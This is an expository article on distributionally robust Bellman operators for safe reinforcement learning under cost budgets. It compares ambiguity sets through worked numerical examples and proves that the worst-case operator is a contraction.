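# Distributionally robust Bellman operators for safe reinforcement learning and why they remain contractions

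## Markov decision processes, safety costs and the ordinary Bellman operator

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act in an environment that responds to its actions. In safe reinforcement learning, the learned behaviour must earn reward while keeping some measured cost, such as the number of collisions, within a set limit. Most of these methods use an idea that the mathematician Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, that the long-run value of a situation equals its immediate reward plus the value of the next situation. A Bellman operator is the rule that calculates value by looking one step ahead in this way.

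A distributionally robust Bellman operator performs the same update as the ordinary operator, but under the least favourable of many possible environments. Engineers want this because they usually train a system in one environment, often a simulator, and use it in another. The robust operator modifies the ordinary one and keeps most of its useful properties, so this section starts with the ordinary one.

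### States, actions and a cost budget

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state $s$ and the agent (the program that acts) takes an action $a$. The agent receives a numerical reward $r(s,a)$, and the environment moves to a random next state $s'$. The *transition kernel* $p$ gives the probability distribution of the next state for each state and action. Each such distribution, $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$, is a row of the kernel and depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state.

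The process has no last step, so sums of future payoffs could grow without limit. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, prevents this by giving a payoff $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon, the time scale over which the future still matters. For $\gamma = 0.9$ it is 10, and if each step costs at most 1, the discounted costs add up to at most 10.

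The constrained Markov decision process, for which the usual reference is Eitan Altman's book of 1999, adds a cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $B$. Queeney and Benosman (2023), in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state the safe learning problem in this form:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le B, \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

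Here $J_r$ is the same sum with reward in place of cost, and the expectation is over the starting state, the policy's actions and the next states drawn from the kernel. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives robotics as an example, with reward for reaching a goal and cost for colliding with obstacles.

A cost budget applies however much reward is available. Subtracting the cost from the reward would be simpler, since it leaves a single number to maximise, but the agent could then accept more cost in exchange for more reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a collision penalty of −100. The agent may still collide if enough reward is available elsewhere, or if the designer got the scale of the penalty wrong. The budget limits only an expectation, however, so a policy can respect it and still take isolated unsafe actions, which is the starting point of *From Cumulative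 Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The budget also changes what an optimal policy looks like. Grand-Clément (2026) proves in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that an ordinary process with finitely many states and actions always has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. With a budget, the optimal policy may have to randomise, a result by Altman that *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) builds on. For example, suppose a machine has a single state and two speeds. Running fast brings reward 1 and cost 1 at each step, running slow brings neither, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the budget is 2. Always running fast costs 10, which exceeds the budget, and always running slow earns nothing. Running fast with probability 0.2 earns 2 and costs 2, which is exactly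 the budget.

### The Bellman operator for cost

Checking the budget means working out what a given policy costs. The *cost value* $V_c^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected discounted cost from state $s$ under $\pi$. The *Q function* $Q_c^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. (Reward has a value and a Q function too, with the same definitions.) What an action costs in the long run is what it costs now, plus $\gamma$ times the expected long-run cost of the next state and action. The Bellman operator for cost under a fixed policy turns that sentence into a rule that applies to any table of guesses $Q$, right or wrong:

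$$(\mathcal{T}_c^{\pi} Q)(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[\,Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

The operator takes a table and returns another of the same size. The true Q function is the operator's *fixed point*, the table it leaves unchanged. Grand-Clément interprets the operator's output as the expected cost of playing for one step and then quitting, with the guessed value as a final cost. On this reading, starting from a table of zeros and applying the operator $k$ times gives the expected cost of the first $k$ steps.

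A second version replaces the policy's next action with the best one. For cost, the best action is the cheapest:

$$(\mathcal{T}_c^{*} Q)(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}\Big[\min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big].$$

For rewards, the operator takes a maximum instead of a minimum and is otherwise the same. The fixed point of $\mathcal{T}_c^{*}$ is the lowest cost that any policy can achieve from each state, and *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) uses it to test feasibility. If this cost is within the budget, some policy keeps the future cost from that state within the budget.

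The policy that minimizes safety cost is rarely the desired one because it ignores reward. For example, a robot can avoid collisions by never moving. Algorithms for the constrained problem therefore rely heavily on the fixed-policy operator. In the scheme that Queeney and Benosman describe, the learner estimates the reward and cost Q functions of its current policy, looks for a policy whose actions have higher reward Q values and an average cost Q value of at most $B$, and then repeats both steps with the new policy.

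### A two-state example

Take a process with two states, Safe and Unsafe. A step in Safe costs 0 and a step in Unsafe costs 1. The policy stays fixed, so the choice of action drops out and only the state matters. From Safe, the chance of being Unsafe at the next step is 0.1; from Unsafe it is 0.5. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the fixed-point equations are

$$V(\text{Safe}) = 0 + 0.9\,\big[\,0.9\,V(\text{Safe}) + 0.1\,V(\text{Unsafe})\,\big],$$
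$$V(\text{Unsafe}) = 1 + 0.9\,\big[\,0.5\,V(\text{Safe}) + 0.5\,V(\text{Unsafe})\,\big].$$

The equation for Safe reduces to $V(\text{Safe}) = (0.09/0.19)\,V(\text{Unsafe})$. Substituting this into the equation for Unsafe gives a cost value of 2.969 when starting from Unsafe and 1.406 when starting from Safe.

So the policy meets a budget of 2 if the process starts in Safe but exceeds it if the process starts in Unsafe. With a random start, it meets the budget as long as the probability of starting in Unsafe is at most 0.38. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) studies this dependence on the starting distribution, which is a general feature of constrained problems. Starting from Safe, the policy meets this budget on expected cost even though the process spends one step in six in Unsafe in the long run.

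### The sup-norm and Banach's theorem

Two equations are easy to solve by hand, but solving larger problems exactly requires inverting a matrix with one row per state. This takes a lot of computation when there are many states, and a learner that does not know the kernel cannot do it at all. The alternative is to apply the operator repeatedly. Starting from zeros, the cost values for Safe and Unsafe become (0, 1), then (0.09, 1.45), then (0.203, 1.693), and continue to rise towards (1.406, 2.969).

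The *sup-norm* distance $\|Q_1 - Q_2\|_\infty$ between two tables is the largest absolute difference between their corresponding entries. By this measure, the error in the example starts at 2.969 and falls to 1.969, 1.519 and 1.276. An operator $\mathcal{T}$ is a *contraction with modulus* $\gamma < 1$ if, for all tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, the sup-norm distance from $\mathcal{T}Q_1$ to $\mathcal{T}Q_2$ is at most $\gamma$ times the distance from $Q_1$ to $Q_2$. Both Bellman operators above are contractions, essentially because neither averaging nor taking a minimum can widen the largest gap between two tables, and the discount then shrinks it.

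Banach proved in 1922 that a contraction on a complete space has exactly one fixed point, and that applying the contraction repeatedly from any starting point converges to it. A complete space is one with no missing limit points, and tables of real numbers satisfy this condition. There cannot be two fixed points, because the operator would have to leave both where they are and also bring them closer together. Each application multiplies the distance to the fixed point by at most $\gamma$, so after $k$ applications the error is at most $\gamma^k$ times the initial error. In the two-state example, this bound guarantees an error below 0.01 after 55 applications, though 49 are enough. Chen and colleagues observe that the number of applications needed grows with the effective horizon, up to a logarithmic factor, and does not depend on the number of states and actions.

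We can also decide when to stop iterating without knowing the fixed point. If one more application of the operator changes no entry by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, the table is already within $\varepsilon$ of the fixed point. Grand-Clément states this rule for value iteration, which applies the best-action operator repeatedly. With $\gamma = 0.9$, if the largest change in the last step is 0.001, the error is at most 0.01.

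Banach's theorem guarantees that the fixed point exists and that iteration converges to it, but showing that its values, such as 1.406, are expected discounted costs takes a separate argument. This argument is short for the ordinary operator, because splitting the total cost into the first step and the rest turns the definition of the cost value into the fixed-point equation. For an operator that takes a worst case over kernels, the corresponding argument can fail, because the worst row at one state may belong to a different kernel from the worst row at another.

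### When the deployment kernel is a different one

The figure of 1.406 holds for the kernel of the training environment, called the *nominal kernel*. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) describe the usual problem with two constrained processes, one for the simulator and one for production. They share the same states, actions, rewards and costs, and differ only in the transition kernel and the distribution of starting states. Because of these differences, a policy that stays within its cost limit in the simulator can exceed it in production.

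In the two-state example, a small change is enough to cause this. If only the chance of going from Safe to Unsafe changes, rising from 0.1 to about 0.153, the cost from Safe reaches 2, and any further rise pushes the cost over the budget. This shift of about five percentage points in one row adds 0.594 to the long-run cost, about eleven times the size of the shift.

As and colleagues prove a bound that accounts for this magnification. The real cost is at most the simulated cost plus a penalty. The penalty is $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)$ times the average distance between the simulated and real rows, where the average is over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. The constant $L$ measures how steeply the real cost value changes from one state to another. For the two-state process with the altered kernel, $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ is 9, $L$ is 1.455 (the difference between the two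 cost values), the row for Safe has moved by 0.0528, and the discounted share of time in Safe under the nominal kernel is 0.859. The product of these four numbers is 0.594, which equals the gap between the real and simulated costs, so the bound is exact here.

Nobody knows $L$ or the distance between the rows before deployment, a limitation As and colleagues acknowledge. The common practice of domain randomisation, which trains on many simulators with randomised physics and averages the cost over them, does not solve this problem. If the real environment has a higher cost than the average, the average understates the danger.

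### Three kinds of uncertainty

"Uncertainty" has several meanings in this literature, and a method that handles one of them may be useless against another.

*Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness within a single kernel. Even if the figures 0.1 and 0.5 are exactly right, one ten-step run from Safe avoids Unsafe altogether with probability 0.35, while another may spend half its steps there. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) notes in its definition that more information does not reduce this randomness. The constrained problem handles it by averaging.

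*Epistemic uncertainty* is estimation error, which more data reduces. If 100 observed departures from Safe include ten to Unsafe, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.1, with a standard error of 0.03. The critical value of 0.153 is less than two standard errors away, so it would be rash to declare the policy safe. After 10,000 departures with the same proportion, the standard error is 0.003, which rules out 0.153, at least for the environment that produced the data.

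*Model uncertainty* is uncertainty about an environment other than the one that produced the data. Queeney and Benosman use the term for irreducible uncertainty about the true environment at deployment, caused by unknown disturbances or modelling errors. If the laboratory floor is dry and the warehouse floor is wet, a million more laboratory transitions will make the laboratory's estimate of 0.1 more precise but won't reduce the uncertainty about the warehouse's figure.

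Authors give different reasons for using a set of plausible kernels. Grand-Clément's reason is estimation error from a finite dataset. Chen and colleagues also face estimation error, because they estimate the nominal kernel from samples, but they guard against departures from that kernel as well. The worst-case calculation is the same in either case, but how useful the resulting guarantee is depends on the reason for the set. A set sized to cover sampling error will shrink as data accumulate, and it may well exclude departures such as the wet floor.

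## Ambiguity sets and the worst-case Bellman operator

The ordinary Bellman operator averages over next states using one row of the transition kernel. The robust operator uses the worst row from a set $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$, called the *ambiguity set* for state $s$ and action $a$. This set usually contains every next-state distribution within some distance (the radius) of the nominal row $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$.

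### The operator for cost and for reward

For cost, the worst row is the one with the highest expected future cost. Under a fixed policy $\pi$, the robust Bellman operator for cost is

$$(\mathcal{T}_{c}^{\pi,\mathcal{U}} Q)(s,a) = c(s,a) + \gamma \sup_{q \,\in\, \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim q}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[\,Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

The supremum is the largest value that the expectation reaches or approaches as $q$ ranges over the set. For reward, the worst row is the one with the lowest expected future reward, so an infimum takes the place of the supremum:

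$$(\mathcal{T}_{r}^{\pi,\mathcal{U}} Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \inf_{q \,\in\, \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim q}\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}\big[\,Q(s',a')\,\big].$$

The fixed point of either operator is the *robust Q function*. If each set contains only the nominal row, both operators reduce to the ordinary ones. If each set contains the nominal row and others, the robust cost is at least the ordinary cost, and the robust reward is at most the ordinary reward.

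Like the ordinary operator, the robust operator also has a best-action version. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, define it for cost, with $\min_{a'} Q(s',a')$ in place of the policy's average. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, define it for reward, with a maximum. Both teams credit the operator to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, who published it separately in 2005. Grand-Clément traces the older idea of a decision process with uncertain transitions to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave.

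Unlike the ordinary operator, the robust one has no fixed matrix to invert, even under a fixed policy, because the worst row depends on the current table $Q$ and can change between applications. Each state-action pair has its own ambiguity set, so the worst row at one pair does not restrict the worst row at another. This independence is called rectangularity. Without it, the fixed point can be higher than the true worst-case cost.

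### Sets of distributions over kernels

Xu and Mannor in 2010, and Yu and Xu in 2016, placed the uncertainty one level higher. In their form the kernel $P$ is itself random, with a distribution $\nu$ that nobody knows exactly. The ambiguity set $\mathcal{M}$ now contains distributions over kernels. (Grand-Clément reserves the term "ambiguity set" for this case and calls a set of kernels an "uncertainty set".) Writing $V(s')$ for the policy's average of $Q(s',a')$, the operator for cost becomes

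$$c(s,a) + \gamma \sup_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}} \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \nu}\Big[\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big].$$

For a single step, this is the earlier operator in another notation. The sum is linear in $P$, so the average over kernels can move inside it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P \sim \nu}\Big[\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')\Big] = \sum_{s'} \bar P_\nu(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad \bar P_\nu = \mathbb{E}_{P \sim \nu}[P].$$

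The average $\bar P_\nu$ is an ordinary kernel, called the *mixture kernel* of $\nu$. For each $(s,a)$, the rows $\bar P_\nu(\cdot \mid s,a)$ with $\nu \in \mathcal{M}$ form a set of next-state distributions. Using this set as $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ gives the same result.

Suppose the chance of going from Safe to Unsafe is 0.1 on a dry floor and 0.6 on a wet one, and the probability of a wet floor is between 0 and 0.2. The mixture chance is then between 0.1 and 0.2. The operator uses only this interval, so how widely the kernels differ has no other effect on the result. For example, a chance known to be 0.2 gives the same update as one that is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3.

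The reduction also relates robust operators to domain randomisation. For one step, averaging over simulators with fixed weights is equivalent to using a set $\mathcal{M}$ with a single member. The robust version lets the weights vary and takes the worst case over them. If any weights are allowed, this is the same as taking the worst simulator at each state and action, because an average never exceeds its largest term.

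Grand-Clément works out a case between these extremes, in which $\mathcal{M}$ contains every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance (defined below) of the uniform distribution over $N$ candidate kernels. For each state, the reduced set then contains every average of $N$ shifted candidates for which the sizes of the shifts, each raised to a suitable power, have an average within a set limit.

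Over many steps, the reduction also requires the kernel to be drawn again at every step. It can fail if the kernel is drawn once and kept, as when a floor stays wet all day, because early transitions give information about later ones.

### Contamination and total variation

Each application of the operator has to find, for every state and action, the largest value of $q \cdot V = \sum_{s'} q(s')V(s')$ over the ambiguity set. A direct search would cover distributions with one entry per state. For the common sets, duality replaces this search with an equivalent minimisation over a single number, which Shi and colleagues point out takes much less computation.

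A single row of the transition matrix is enough to compare the ambiguity sets. Suppose a delivery robot enters a corridor and the next state is Clear, Scrape or Crash, with cost values 1, 3 and 10. In training, it reached Clear with probability 0.7 and Scrape with probability 0.3, and it never crashed. Under these nominal probabilities, the expected cost value is 1.6.

The *contamination* set contains every mixture $(1-R)p + Rq$, where $q$ is any distribution at all and $R$ lies between 0 and 1. The worst choice of $q$ puts all its probability on the most expensive state, so the inner problem has an explicit solution:

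$$(1-R)\; p \cdot V + R \max_{s'} V(s').$$

Every nominal probability is multiplied by $1-R$, and the remaining mass $R$ goes to the worst state. With $R = 0.1$, the row becomes 0.63, 0.27 and 0.10, and the expectation rises to 2.44. The model describes an environment that behaves normally except that, at each step, it jumps to the worst state with probability $R$. Wang and Zou take this model from Huber's work on robust detection in the 1960s.

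The *total-variation* distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, which equals the amount of probability that must move to turn one into the other. For a ball of radius $\sigma$, the worst distribution takes $\sigma$ of probability from the cheapest next states and gives it to the most expensive one. With radius 0.1, the corridor row becomes 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the expectation is 2.5. Shi and colleagues state the dual for rewards, and reversing the signs gives the version for costs:

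$$\sup_{q} \; q \cdot V = \min_{\alpha} \Big\{ \sum_{s'} p(s') \max\big(V(s'), \alpha\big) + \sigma \big( \max_{s'} V(s') - \alpha \big) \Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ ranges from the smallest to the largest value of $V$. The best $\alpha$ marks how far up the scale of costs the removal of probability has to go. If the cheapest state alone has at least $\sigma$ of nominal probability, the formula simplifies to $p \cdot V$ plus $\sigma$ times the gap between the largest and smallest values. In the corridor this gives $1.6 + 0.1 \times 9 = 2.5$.

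The contamination set with parameter $R$ lies inside the total-variation ball of radius $R$, since it moves at most $R$ of probability. Enlarging a set cannot lower its worst-case cost, as the figures 2.44 and 2.5 illustrate, so the total-variation set is at least as conservative. Wang and Zou note the inclusion but wrongly call the total-variation set less conservative.

### Kullback-Leibler and chi-square

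The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_{s'} q(s') \ln \big( q(s')/p(s') \big)$ measures change by ratios of probabilities. Raising a probability from 0.1 to 0.2 in a row with two outcomes gives a divergence of 0.044, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 gives 0.020. Rare events can therefore gain less probability than common ones under the same radius.

To solve the inner problem over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$, one attaches a price $\lambda$ to each unit of divergence and maximises $q \cdot V - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. The maximiser multiplies each nominal probability by $e^{V(s')/\lambda}$ and rescales the result so that it sums to one. Substituting it back leaves a problem in $\lambda$ alone:

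$$\sup_{q} \; q \cdot V = \inf_{\lambda > 0} \Big\{ \lambda \varepsilon + \lambda \ln \sum_{s'} p(s')\, e^{V(s')/\lambda} \Big\}.$$

Smirnova, Dohmatob and Mary (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, carry out these steps for a ball around action probabilities, and the algebra is the same for next states. When the radius is small, the Lagrange multiplier on the radius constraint is large and the row barely changes. As the radius grows, the multiplier falls and the row tilts more strongly towards high-cost states. In the corridor with $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the optimal multiplier is about 4.8. The odds of Scrape against Clear rise by a factor of 1.52, which raises the probability of Scrape from 0.3 to 0.394 and the expectation to 1.79.

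The *chi-square* divergence is $\sum_{s'} \big(q(s') - p(s')\big)^2 / p(s')$. For a ball of radius $\sigma$ that is not too large, the worst case is the nominal mean plus a multiple of the nominal standard deviation:

$$\sup_{q} \; q \cdot V = p \cdot V + \sqrt{\sigma \, \mathrm{Var}_p(V)}.$$

The formula follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which limits $q \cdot V - p \cdot V$ to the square root of the divergence times the standard deviation of $V$. The two sides are equal when $q$ changes each nominal probability in proportion to $V(s')$ minus its mean. In the corridor the standard deviation is 0.917, so a radius of 0.04 gives $1.6 + 0.2 \times 0.917 = 1.78$.

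The condition is that this $q$ must not contain negative probabilities. The cheapest state loses the largest fraction of its probability, so it is enough to check that $\sqrt{\sigma}$ times the gap between the mean and the smallest value of $V$ is at most the standard deviation. (The smallest value here is over next states with positive nominal probability.) In the corridor, the condition holds up to a radius of 2.33, at which point all the probability is on Scrape. Beyond that, the simple formula gives too high a cost. Shi and colleagues give a dual that holds at every radius, and its version for costs is

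$$\sup_{q} \; q \cdot V = \min_{\alpha} \Big\{ p \cdot V_\alpha + \sqrt{\sigma\, \mathrm{Var}_p(V_\alpha)} \Big\}, \qquad V_\alpha(s') = \max\big(V(s'), \alpha\big).$$

Raising the lowest values of $V$ to a common level $\alpha$ removes the negative probabilities. When the condition holds, the best $\alpha$ is the smallest value of $V$, so $V$ is unchanged and the simple formula applies.

### Wasserstein

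None of these measures takes account of which states resemble each other. The *Wasserstein* distance does, because it charges for moving probability according to how far it moves. It requires a distance $d(x,y)$ between states, and the distance of order $k$ between $q$ and $p$ is

$$W_k(q,p) = \Big( \min_{\text{plans}} \sum_{x,y} m(x,y)\, d(x,y)^k \Big)^{1/k},$$

where a plan $m(x,y)$ states how much probability moves from $x$ to $y$ in turning $p$ into $q$. Neufeld and Sester, in *Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*, use balls of this kind. With radius $\varepsilon$ and costs in place of their rewards, the dual is

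$$\sup_{q} \; q \cdot V = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda \varepsilon^k + \sum_{x} p(x) \max_{y} \big[\, V(y) - \lambda\, d(x,y)^k \,\big] \Big\}.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ again sets a penalty, this time on moving probability between states. The worst-case distribution moves the probability of each nominal next state $x$ to the state $y$ with the highest cost value after subtracting the penalty for moving from $x$ to $y$. If $\lambda$ is high, all the probability stays at the nominal next states.

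Suppose Clear, Scrape and Crash lie on a line, one unit apart, and the ambiguity set is an order-1 Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1. Moving probability from Scrape to Crash raises the cost by 7 per unit of distance, while moving it from Clear to Crash raises it by 9 over two units, or 4.5 per unit. The worst case therefore moves 0.1 from Scrape to Crash, with multiplier $\lambda = 7$ and an expected cost of 2.3. With a total-variation ball of the same radius, the worst case moves probability from Clear instead, because total variation ignores distance.

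### Next states that never occurred in training

The corridor row is chosen so that Crash has no nominal probability, and the sets differ most in how they treat it:

| Ambiguity set | Radius | Clear | Scrape | Crash | Expected cost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal row only | none | 0.700 | 0.300 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Contamination | 0.1 | 0.630 | 0.270 | 0.100 | 2.44 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 2.50 |
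| Kullback-Leibler | 0.02 | 0.606 | 0.394 | 0 | 1.79 |
| Chi-square | 0.04 | 0.608 | 0.392 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Wasserstein, order 1 | 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 2.30 |

The radii are in different units, so the expectation alone does not show which set is more cautious. The zeros under Crash, however, remain at every radius, because the Kullback-Leibler and chi-square divergences are both infinite for any distribution that gives probability to a state with zero probability in the nominal row. The worst-case expectation over either set therefore cannot exceed 3, the cost value of Scrape.

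This limit matters when the nominal row comes from data. An event with probability 0.01 is absent from 100 samples about 37 percent of the time, and every distribution in a Kullback-Leibler ball around the observed frequencies then gives it probability zero. For this reason, Neufeld and Sester prefer the Wasserstein distance when the reference distribution comes from historical observations that the future may not repeat. They recommend Kullback-Leibler when the designer is confident about which next states are possible.

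An ambiguity set can also be too broad and include impossible transitions. A contamination or total-variation set can let the robot jump from any corridor to the worst state in the table, even if that state is at the far end of the building. In a Wasserstein ball, moving probability to a more distant state uses more of the allowed radius, but this helps only if the distance between states reflects how the environment fails.

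Definitions vary on whether an ambiguity set can give probability to next states that the nominal row rules out. Li, Wang and Si (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning*, do not allow this. With that restriction, a total-variation ball could not reach Crash either.

### The two-state example in the worst case

Suppose the ambiguity set is a total-variation ball of radius 0.1 around each row of the two-state process. Unsafe has the higher cost value, so the worst case always moves 0.1 of probability from Safe to Unsafe. The chance of being Unsafe at the next step rises from 0.1 to 0.2 from Safe, and from 0.5 to 0.6 from Unsafe. Starting from zeros, the first three applications of the robust operator give the values (0, 1), (0.18, 1.54) and (0.407, 1.896) for Safe and Unsafe.

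Since the worst rows stay the same from then on, the fixed point again solves two linear equations:

$$V(\text{Safe}) = 0.9\,\big[\,0.8\,V(\text{Safe}) + 0.2\,V(\text{Unsafe})\,\big],$$
$$V(\text{Unsafe}) = 1 + 0.9\,\big[\,0.4\,V(\text{Safe}) + 0.6\,V(\text{Unsafe})\,\big].$$

Solving gives worst-case costs of 2.8125 from Safe and 4.375 from Unsafe, compared with nominal costs of 1.406 and 2.969. The worst-case cost from Safe is twice the nominal one and exceeds the budget of 2. A contamination set with $R = 0.1$ gives chances of 0.19 and 0.55 and a cost of 2.53 from Safe, which also exceeds the budget.

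A constrained problem also needs a robust reward value, and the worst kernel for reward may differ from the worst kernel for cost. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step in Unsafe, perhaps because the useful work is close to people. The worst rows for reward then move probability towards Safe, so the chance of leaving Safe falls from 0.1 to 0 and the robust reward from Safe is 0. No single kernel produces both a cost of 2.8125 and a reward of 0, so a learner that uses both operators guards against two different environments.

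### Choosing the radius

All of these results depend on the radius, and Shi and colleagues remark that researchers often pick the set by hand. Wang and Zou treat $R$ as a design parameter that is an input to the algorithm. The radius can vary from row to row, so a designer can use a small radius for transitions they know well.

If the ambiguity set is meant to cover sampling error, its radius can come from a statistical bound. For a row with two possible next states, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the estimated probability is within 0.136 of the true one after 100 samples, and within 0.0136 after 10,000. In such a row, this error equals the total-variation distance between the estimated and true distributions. Rows with more possible next states generally need a larger radius for the same number of samples.

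For model uncertainty, the radius has to come from outside knowledge, such as measurements on several kinds of floor. Alternatively, the designer can work backwards from the budget and judge whether the shift that would exhaust it is plausible. In the two-state process with a total-variation ball of radius $\sigma$, the worst-case cost from Safe is $14.0625\,(0.1 + \sigma)$ for radii up to 0.5. It reaches the budget of 2 at a radius of 0.042, a shift of about four percentage points. This tolerance is smaller than the 0.053 found earlier because both rows can now change, not just the row for Safe.

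An overly large radius may rule out useful policies because of environments that will never occur. It can also leave the constrained problem with no solution, which happens if even the safest policy exceeds the budget in the worst case.

### Another operator with the same name

The phrase "distributionally robust Bellman operator" also has a different meaning. Smirnova and colleagues leave the transition kernel alone and put the Kullback-Leibler ball around the policy's action distribution. For a reward value $V$, their operator is

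$$\min_{\tilde\pi} \; \mathcal{T}^{\tilde\pi} V \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid s)\big) \le \epsilon(s) \text{ for every } s,$$

where $\mathcal{T}^{\tilde\pi}$ is the ordinary operator for the altered policy $\tilde\pi$. The worst policy in the ball takes low-value actions more often than $\pi$ does, which lowers the estimated value of states where a poor action would do a lot of damage.

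The ambiguity set is meant to make exploration cautious while value estimates still rest on few samples. Its radius shrinks as visits to a state increase, so that learning still converges to the ordinary optimal policy. In the convergence theorem, however, the radius is zero in states with fewer visits than average, so the least explored states get no extra caution.

This operator does not protect against a changed environment. If the policy is deterministic, the Kullback-Leibler ball around it contains only the policy itself, so the operator is the ordinary Bellman operator. In the two-state process, where the action makes no difference, the cost version of the operator gives 1.406 from Safe at any radius, even if the deployed robot faces chances of 0.2 and 0.6.

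## Why the worst-case operator is still a contraction

The ordinary Bellman operator applies the same row of the kernel to any two tables, so its outputs differ by a discounted average of the differences between the tables. The robust operator may apply a different row to each. Suppose one table gives Clear, Scrape and Crash the cost values $V_1 = (1, 3, 10)$ and another gives them $V_2 = (1, 3, 2)$. With a total-variation ball of radius 0.1 around the corridor row, the worst case for $V_1$ moves probability from Clear to Crash, and the expectation is 2.5. The worst case for $V_2$ moves probability from Clear to Scrape, which has the highest cost value in that table, and the expectation is 1.8.

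In this example, switching rows does not push the outputs further apart than the tables were, since the tables differ by 8 at Crash and the expectations differ by only 0.7. In general, the robust operator is a contraction with modulus $\gamma$, the same as the ordinary operator.

### The proof

Take two bounded tables $Q_1$ and $Q_2$, and let $d = \|Q_1 - Q_2\|_\infty$ be the sup-norm distance between them. Write $V_1(s')$ and $V_2(s')$ for the policy's average of each table in state $s'$, and $\mathcal{T}$ for the robust cost operator under that policy. At any state-action pair, the immediate cost $c(s,a)$ appears in both outputs and cancels, which leaves

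$$(\mathcal{T}Q_1)(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}Q_2)(s,a) = \gamma \Big[ \sup_{q \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} q \cdot V_1 \;-\; \sup_{q \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} q \cdot V_2 \Big].$$

The next step replaces the difference of two suprema by a single supremum. For every row $q$ in the set,

$$q \cdot V_1 = q \cdot V_2 + q \cdot (V_1 - V_2) \;\le\; \sup_{q'} q' \cdot V_2 + \sup_{q'} q' \cdot (V_1 - V_2).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on $q$, so it is also an upper bound on $\sup_q q \cdot V_1$. Moving one term across gives

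$$\sup_q q \cdot V_1 - \sup_q q \cdot V_2 \;\le\; \sup_q q \cdot (V_1 - V_2).$$

We use the worst row for $V_1$ on both tables. That row may not be the worst one for $V_2$, so using it can only lower the figure for $V_2$ and widen the gap. In the corridor, the worst row for $V_1$ is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). It gives 2.5 for $V_1$ and 1.7 for $V_2$, so the gap is 0.8 instead of 0.7.

Some ambiguity sets have no worst row. If a designer allows every crash probability strictly below 0.1, the expectation approaches its supremum without reaching it. In that case we pick a small number $\eta > 0$ and a row $q_\eta$ whose expectation $q_\eta \cdot V_1$ is within $\eta$ of the supremum. Using this row on both tables gives

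$$\sup_q q \cdot V_1 - \sup_q q \cdot V_2 \;\le\; q_\eta \cdot V_1 + \eta - q_\eta \cdot V_2 \;=\; q_\eta \cdot (V_1 - V_2) + \eta.$$

Since $\eta$ can be as small as we like, it drops out of the final bound.

What remains is an average. The entries of $q$ are non-negative and sum to one, so $q \cdot (V_1 - V_2)$ cannot exceed the largest entry of $V_1 - V_2$. Each entry of $V_1 - V_2$ is in turn an average of $Q_1 - Q_2$ over the policy's actions, and so it cannot exceed $d$. The difference between the outputs is therefore at most $\gamma d$. Exchanging $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ gives the same bound in the other direction, and because the bound is the same at every state-action pair,

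$$\sup_{s,a}\,\big|(\mathcal{T}Q_1)(s,a) - (\mathcal{T}Q_2)(s,a)\big| \le \gamma d.$$

The left-hand side is the sup-norm distance between the two outputs, so the operator is a contraction with modulus $\gamma$.

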